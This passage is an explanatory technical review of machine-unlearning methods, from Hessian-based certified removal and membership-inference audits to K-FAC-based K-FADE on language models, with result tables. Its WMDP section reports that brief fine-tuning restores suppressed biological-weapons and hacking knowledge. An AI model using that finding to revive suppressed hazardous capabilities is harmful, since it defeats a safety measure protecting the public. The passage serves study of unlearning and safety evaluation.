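The team deleted 1,000 random training images from each of three networks and averaged the results over three runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains house numbers.

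| Network and data | Model | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | Original | 98.30% | 98.37% | 97.50% |
| | Retrained | 97.20% | 98.27% | 97.19% |
| | Updated | 97.60% | 98.28% | 97.37% |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | Original | 87.97% | 90.71% | 83.04% |
| | Retrained | 82.67% | 90.10% | 82.39% |
| | Updated | 87.83% | 90.68% | 83.04% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Original | 94.53% | 95.00% | 93.26% |
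| | Retrained | 93.13% | 95.73% | 93.34% |
| | Updated | 93.73% | 94.61% | 92.94% |

On CIFAR-10, the retrained network is about as accurate on the forgotten images as on test images, because it was trained on neither. The original network is 5.3 points more accurate than the retrained one on the forgotten images, and the update removed only 0.14 points of that difference. A simple alternative, one pass of training that raises the loss on the forgotten images, brought accuracy on those images closer to the retrained network's, at 79.60%, but lowered test accuracy to 78.66%.

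On MNIST and SVHN, the updated network's accuracy on the forgotten images is between that of the original network and the retrained one. But it differs from the original by only 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, or seven and eight images out of 1,000, which is no more than the variation between runs. On SVHN, the update also lowered accuracy on the retained and test images, as random noise would.

The update was more than ten times faster than retraining. Training for one further pass on the retained data was faster still.

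### Membership inference as a test of removal

Membership inference means trying to tell training examples from new ones. It can test removal because, as *SMI* (2026) explains, a model should treat successfully removed examples like examples it never saw.

Zhang and colleagues used an attack that Min Chen and colleagues published in 2021. The attack compares the models before and after a deletion, and the table gives the share of its guesses that were right.

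| Data | Against the retrained network | Against the updated network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| SVHN | 90.5% | 88.6% |

The attack succeeds against the retrained network, which contains nothing about the deleted images. The information it uses must therefore come from elsewhere, and the obvious source is the original model, which was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues add that they trained the attack on retrained networks, which makes those networks easier to attack. Similar scores for the two networks therefore do not show that the update removed anything.

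The team also counted how many training passes each network needed to relearn the deleted images. Most methods got back to the original network's loss on those images within one pass, so the team chose a much lower target loss to distinguish them. On CIFAR-10, the updated network took 25 passes to reach the lower target and the retrained network took 17. The retrained network had never seen the deleted images, so the updated network's slower relearning probably reflects damage from the noise and is weak evidence of removal.

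*SMI* also reviews work arguing that a yes-or-no membership test is too coarse for approximate removal, and that researchers should measure how completely a model has forgotten each example.

### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

A certificate is an upper limit on ε, and an audit can look for a lower one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, run a removal method many times and measure how well an auditor can guess what it removed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, each run works as follows:

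1. Set aside 4,500 candidate images and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a network on 40,500 other images plus the chosen half, then use the removal method to delete the chosen half.
3. Give the auditor only the final network's predictions. The auditor names 1,500 candidates as most likely to have been in the training data and 1,500 as least likely, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses. Guessing at random gives about 1,500 out of 3,000.

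The auditor first does 50 practice runs, knowing which images were chosen in each. For each image, the auditor fits one bell curve to the network's confidence in the runs where the image was chosen and another to its confidence in the runs where it was not. In the real runs, the auditor checks which curve fits better. The auditor also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, but never sees the model from before the deletion.

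The conversion to ε uses the definition of certified removal with δ = 0. The distribution of each updated model must be within a factor e^ε of the distribution of the same retrained model, so the distributions of two updated models with different forget sets must be within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. This limits how much the final network can reveal about which images were chosen.

In the smallest case there are two candidates, and exactly one was in the training data. The auditor can be right with probability at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 1). If the auditor is right 95% of the time, e^(2ε) must be at least 19, so ε is at least about 1.47. With thousands of candidates, the same reasoning limits the number of correct guesses, and the paper converts the average score over ten runs into a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence.

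### What the audit found

The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three methods on CIFAR-100 in two tests. In one test the forgotten images were a random sample, and in the other they came from largely different categories than the retained images. The accuracies are from the random-sample test.

| Method | Lower bound, random sample | Lower bound, different categories | Retained images | Forgotten images | Test images |
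|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update of Zhang and colleagues | 142.5 | 10 | 69% | 67% | 51% |
| Further training on the retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 93% | 59% | 53% |
| Raising the loss on the forgotten data, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 92% | 59% | 54% |

For the random sample, the Hessian-based update had the highest bound of any method in the audit. By the formula, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to an auditor who gets about 71% of the 3,000 guesses right. The accuracies also suggest incomplete removal. The updated network labelled 67% of the forgotten images correctly but only 51% of the test images, whereas a retrained network should do about equally well on both.

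On a second task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, the Hessian-based update did better. Its bound was 4.18, compared with 16.06 for further training on the retained data, but raising the loss on the forgotten text had a bound of only 0.17.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the result on CIFAR-100 to the network's non-convex loss and write that the certificate assumes a convex one. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not assume convexity, but it does require damping above ‖H‖ and noise that matches the error limit. The audit used damping of 0.0005 and noise of 0.001, which do not meet these conditions, so it does not refute the theorem. It does test the method much as Zhang and colleagues ran it, since they also chose noise of 0.001 for their larger networks.

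With δ = 0, the audit also tests a stricter guarantee than the method provides, because Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0 at any finite ε. The paper gives a version of the audit for δ above zero, but with this many guesses even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes it useless. A lower bound of 142.5 is also compatible with most of the 100 to 5,000 range that Zhang and colleagues report.

The audit's formula for the update may be wrong. It subtracts the inverse Hessian times the forget set's gradient, which would make the network fit the deleted images better. A later passage describes the gradient as the retained set's, which would be correct to subtract. If the code followed the formula as printed, the method leaks less than the audit reported.

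### How much the audit can detect

A low bound in this audit is weak evidence of removal. The method of Koloskova and colleagues, which adds noise during further training and uses no Hessian, had a bound of about zero even with settings that certify only ε = 100,000. Either the method removes far more than its certificate guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested convex losses, including a model with one parameter, to find out how close an audit can get to the certified ε. They applied the Newton update of Sekhari and colleagues and fitted the bell curves to the weight itself. The audit's lower bound was 0.29 for a certificate of ε = 5 and 2.3 for ε = 100.

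Much of this gap comes from the error limit in the certificate. The team searched for data that would bring the true error as close as possible to Sekhari and colleagues' limit, and the error reached 22% of it. For logistic regression it reached only 0.003%, and the lower bound on ε was zero. The noise there is tens of thousands of times larger than needed for the true error.

For the deep network, the audit also tested whether more noise would help.

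| Noise per parameter | Lower bound on ε | Retained images | Forgotten images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 69% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 53% | 51% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 22% | 21% | 19% |

The auditor keeps finding traces of the deleted images until the noise is so high that the network mislabels four out of five test images.

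## Language models: cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

A language model's Hessian is far too large to store or invert. Sampled recursions and stochastic cubic regularisation use Hessian–vector products instead, but compute each product from only a small batch of retained data. Other researchers store a compact approximation of the Hessian, which they can fit to much more data, or update only part of the model. Researchers first used both approaches on image classifiers.

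### Fisher forgetting: only the diagonal

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) starts from a Newton update with added noise and replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. To build this matrix, the owner runs each retained input through the network and draws a label at random from the network's predictions. The owner then takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, multiplies each entry of the gradient by every entry, and averages the products over the retained set. For logistic regression, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian.

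The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so Golatkar and colleagues kept only its d diagonal entries. Inverting a diagonal matrix takes one division per weight, but the diagonal omits the way one weight can compensate for another. They found it too crude for a Newton step, so Fisher forgetting skips the step and only adds noise to the weights. The noise on each weight has standard deviation c/F^¼, where F is the weight's diagonal entry and c sets the strength. A weight whose entry is 10,000 times smaller receives ten times as much noise. Most of the noise therefore falls on weights that barely affect the model's predictions on the retained data, including any that matter only for the deleted data.

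In one test, they removed 100 images of one category from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The original network mislabelled none of these images, the retrained network mislabelled 19.3%, and the network with added noise mislabelled 23.3%. The noise also raised the error from 0% to 8.0% on retained images and from 14.4% to 19.8% on test images.

Golatkar and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the noisy network and a retrained network with similar noise, instead of giving an (ε, δ) guarantee. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. On a small logistic regression, the bound was below 1 nat, the unit of KL divergence. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, it was about 33,400 nats. Two bell curves of the same shape have that divergence when their centres are about 260 standard deviations apart, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The true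 divergence may be lower, because the bound allows for an attacker who knows the random seed used in training.

### L-CODEC: a Newton step on a few parameters

Mehta, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians*, kept the Newton step but applied it to only p of the d parameters. To choose them, they used L-CODEC, a statistical measure of how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. One deletion works as follows:

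1. Make many copies of the deleted example, add a little random noise to each, and run them through the network. Record the loss and the activations, which are the signals inside the network.
2. Use L-CODEC to find a small group of activations that leaves the others with nothing more to reveal about the loss.
3. Take the weights that feed these activations, and estimate their p-by-p Hessian from differences between gradients.
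4. Apply the Newton update to these weights, add noise, and leave all the others unchanged.

Inverting the smaller matrix takes on the order of p³ operations instead of d³. One deletion from ResNet-50, an image network with about 24 million parameters, took about three minutes. But p has to stay small to limit memory use. In a face-recognition network, one layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The Hessian for the weights feeding one output takes up 2.5 GB, and the Hessian for three outputs takes up 23 GB. Mehta and colleagues therefore updated only the weights feeding one output at a time in this network.

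Freezing the other weights also changes the answer, because they can no longer adjust to offset a change in the chosen ones.

Mehta and colleagues also tried the method on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to sort contract clauses into 13 types. As they deleted clauses of one type, accuracy on that type fell quickly, while overall accuracy fell slowly. A higher ε, which means less noise, allowed more deletions.

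Mehta and colleagues state a theorem that gives (ε′, δ′)-certified removal for any ε′ and δ′ above the chosen ε and δ. The theorem does not extend to ordinary networks, because the method takes its noise from Sekhari and colleagues' formula, which requires a strongly convex loss. For networks, Mehta and colleagues assume that training ends at a point where the loss curves upward, which they acknowledge is generally not the case. They use damping and a penalty on large weights to come closer to that condition, but these do not ensure it, so the values of ε in their network experiments set the noise and are not proven guarantees.

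### The Gauss–Newton matrix

A language model reads a passage and gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The weights affect the loss only through these scores, and the Gauss–Newton matrix uses this to simplify the Hessian:

G = average of JᵀH_zJ over the retained text

J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores. G approximates the scores as linear in the weights, so it leaves out the curvature of the network itself.

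Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct token. This loss is convex in the scores, so H_z has no negative eigenvalues. For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀH_z(Jv), which cannot be negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues either.

The two-parameter model that predicts ab shows the difference. At a = b = 1, with only the target 0.9 left, its Hessian has eigenvalues of 2.1 and −0.1. The slopes of the prediction are (1, 1), so both rows of G are (1, 1) and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The direction in which the loss curves downward is flat under G. G has no inverse, so the owner still has to add damping, but a small amount makes every eigenvalue positive.

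With cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher information matrix. It also measures how much an update changes the model's output. If the weights move by a small step s, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the retained text is about ½sᵀGs.

### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

G still has d² entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, reduces that number by making two assumptions. The first is that gradients in different layers are unrelated, which leaves one block of G per layer. The second is that, within a layer, the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs.

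The gradient of the weight from input j to output i is the value of input j times the gradient at output i. Each entry of the block covers two weights, so it is the average of a product of two inputs and two output gradients. Under the independence assumption, this equals the average product of the inputs times the average product of the output gradients. The owner only has to store a matrix A of average products between inputs and a matrix S of average products between output gradients. The block is their Kronecker product, S ⊗ A, which contains every entry of S multiplied by every entry of A.

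A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up 1.1 petabytes in single precision. A and S have 16.8 million entries each and together take up 134 MB, twice as much as the weights.

The inverse of S ⊗ A is S⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹, so the owner inverts the two small matrices separately. For this layer, that takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ for the full block. To apply the inverse, the owner arranges the layer's gradient as a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and multiplies it by S⁻¹ on one side and A⁻¹ on the other.

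The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight. On half the tokens its input is 2 and its output gradient is 0, and on the other half the input is 0 and the output gradient is 2. The weight's gradient is always 0, so its true curvature is 0. But the squared input and the squared output gradient both average 2, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 4. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each of K-FAC's principal directions, and would correctly find 0 here. For the layer described above, EK-FAC stores another 16.8 million numbers.

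### The update

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, built a removal method called K-FADE on these approximations. It looks for the step that raises the loss on the forget set as much as possible for a given change in the model's predictions on the retained text. The solution is a step in the direction G⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient of the forget set. This is the direction of the Newton update, with G in place of the Hessian. Each step works as follows:

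1. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC to the retained text at the current weights, add damping and invert.
2. Compute g on one portion of the forget set.
3. Compute r = G⁻¹g.
4. Add αr/√(gᵀr) to the weights, where α is a step size that the owner chooses.

Dividing by √(gᵀr) fixes the predicted KL divergence on the retained text at α²/2 per step, if damping is negligible. But it discards the length of the Newton step, which the deleted data determined. In a model with one parameter, the K-FADE step has length α/√G however large the forget gradient is, so the model's owner has to find the right α by testing.

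McKinney and colleagues derive the same direction from the influence function by assuming that the network is linear near its current weights and that training has converged. They do not know how much error these assumptions introduce, and they give no formal guarantee.

The method changes only the weights that increase and reduce the signal's dimension in the network's feed-forward layers, so the deleted data still influences the other weights. The changed weights make up 52% of the parameters of Mistral 7B, a common open model.

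Fitting the matrix takes most of the time. In tests on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size. The time for one stage, the eigendecomposition, grows with the cube of a layer's width, so that stage took longer for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 14-billion-parameter model with narrower layers.

An owner could save time by fitting the matrix before any deletion request. But the owner would not yet know which data to leave out, so the fit would include the forget set. McKinney and colleagues found that including it generally made the update damage other outputs more.

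### Comparison with a retrained model

K-FADE comes closest to removal in the original sense on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The owner fine-tunes a pretrained language model on all the authors, then tries to make it forget some of them. The retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

TOFU compares the outputs of the two models. For each question about a forgotten author, it measures how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to similar wrong ones. A statistical test then compares these preferences with the retrained model's. The p-value, called forget quality, is near 1 when the test finds no difference and near 0 when the difference is obvious. Model utility combines several scores on other questions. Word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers is 1 for a perfect match.

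The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after removing 10% of the authors. SimNPO trains the model away from its original answers, and SOUL is an earlier second-order method that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Word overlap, retained authors | Word overlap, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| K-FADE, one step | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
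| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

K-FADE has by far the best forget quality, but the update also degrades the model's answers. Word overlap on the retained authors falls to about half the retrained model's, and on the forgotten authors it falls below that of a model that was never trained on them. When McKinney and colleagues removed 5% of the authors and asked which genre one forgotten author writes in, the retrained model answered horror, while the K-FADE model repeated fragments of the author's name. A reader can tell the two models apart from these answers, although the forget-quality test did not distinguish them on this forget set (p = 0.87).

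McKinney and colleagues also tried a range of step sizes, and the table includes the result with the highest product of forget quality and model utility. Measuring forget quality requires the retrained model, so an owner who wants to avoid retraining could not choose the step size α this way.

In tests on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well as approximations of G. A diagonal approximation could also reach high forget quality, but only with much more damage to other outputs. Fitting the full EK-FAC took about as long as retraining on TOFU's few thousand questions. Fitting K-FAC, or fitting EK-FAC to fewer examples, was faster.

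### Suppressing unwanted outputs

A developer may want a model to stop giving dangerous answers without knowing which training documents led to them. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for such answers with multiple-choice questions on topics such as biological weapons and hacking, where guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark supplies documents on each topic as a forget set, whether or not the model trained on them. McKinney and colleagues used thousands of Wikipedia passages as the retained text and added harmless cybersecurity documents for the hacking steps.

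They took eight steps on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and changed only layers 3 to 6. They raised a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The margin loss compares the correct token's score with the scores of all the others, and its slope in the correct token's score is always −1, whereas the slope of cross-entropy is only −0.001 when the model gives that token a probability of 99.9%.

The table compares K-FADE with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals on the forget set, and ELM, which steers the model toward harmless answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench scores written answers out of 10. The last column shows the average KL divergence per token from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions.

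| Model | Biology questions | Hacking questions | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |

All three methods reduce accuracy on the dangerous questions to nearly the level of guessing, and K-FADE changes the answers to ordinary instructions the least. The damage is concentrated in a few topics. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, a standard school question, the K-FADE model produced strings of brackets and the syllable "Ant". G protects outputs only on text similar to the passages used to fit it, and a general sample of Wikipedia contains little virology.

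When the goal is to suppress outputs, the retained text is no longer the training data minus the forget set, so there is no retrained model to compare against. Certified removal bounds the difference between the distributions of updated and retrained models, so an (ε, δ) guarantee is undefined here. McKinney and colleagues note that their setting, in which the developer decides what to forget and wants to keep the model useful, does not cover people who withdraw their own data.

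A model can stop producing a withdrawn record while its weights still carry the record's influence, and the person who withdrew it needs that influence removed. In a 2024 preprint, Bui and colleagues call matching a retrained model's predictions weak unlearning and matching its parameters strong unlearning. Certified removal is a form of strong unlearning, while TOFU tests for weak unlearning.

### Further training brings the knowledge back

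When McKinney and colleagues continued training the suppressed Zephyr models for 200 steps with 8 examples each, nearly all of the accuracy on the biology questions returned. For RMU and ELM, training on Wikipedia text alone restored it. Since 1,600 passages of general text could hardly have taught the models virology, the knowledge must still have been in their weights. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia training better, but training on harmless biology papers undid its suppression too. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, likewise concludes that most methods hide unwanted abilities without removing them.

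An owner who controls the weights can reapply the suppression with little computation. They subtract the original weights from the suppressed weights, store the difference, and add it to the model after further training. Adding the difference lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models that had trained on part of the forget set, and worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service could add the difference to every customer's version. This method does not help once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model and leave the difference out.

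### Updating only the adapters

An owner can also make d smaller before training starts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-2 adapter has 16,384 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bui and colleagues used such adapters to train Llama-2-7B to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics. The model had 6.6 billion parameters, of which 1,064,960 were trainable. The Hessian for those trainable parameters is still too large for a graphics card's memory, so the team used the stochastic cubic method.

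Each deletion request took 85 seconds on average, compared with 4,792 seconds for retraining the adapters. According to the published settings, the method samples at most 150 retained articles per request, while retraining passes over all of them. The relabelling method DELETE took 134 seconds.

The team ran two tests, each over several rounds of deletion. They removed a whole topic in one and a random 10% of the articles in the other.

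| Model | Topic removed: deleted articles | Topic removed: retained articles | Topic removed: test articles | Random 10%: deleted articles | Random 10%: retained articles | Random 10%: test articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 95.2% | 70.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Original | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Updated | 4.0% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 91.5% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

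The update nearly erased the model's ability to recognise the deleted topic and lowered its accuracy on the retained articles by about five points. DELETE came closer to the retrained model, with 0% accuracy on the deleted articles and 93.5% on the retained ones. After the random deletions, the updated model was three to four points less accurate than the retrained one, while the original model was within one point of it. In the random-deletion case, accuracy cannot show whether the update removed any particular article, because the retrained model classifies the deleted articles almost as well as a model trained on them.

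TOFU is a more telling test because its invented facts appear nowhere else. With 2.1 million adapter parameters, the update took 340 seconds and retraining took 901. Bui and colleagues then ran a membership inference attack to distinguish forgotten questions from unseen ones of the same kind, with a score of 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. The attack scored 99.0 against the original model, 97.5 against the updated one and 63.7 against the retrained one, so an attacker could still identify which questions the updated model had trained on.

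This run has no (ε, δ) guarantee because the cubic method has no certificate. Even a certificate for the adapters would not cover the pretrained weights, just as a certificate for a model trained on frozen features would not cover the feature extractor.
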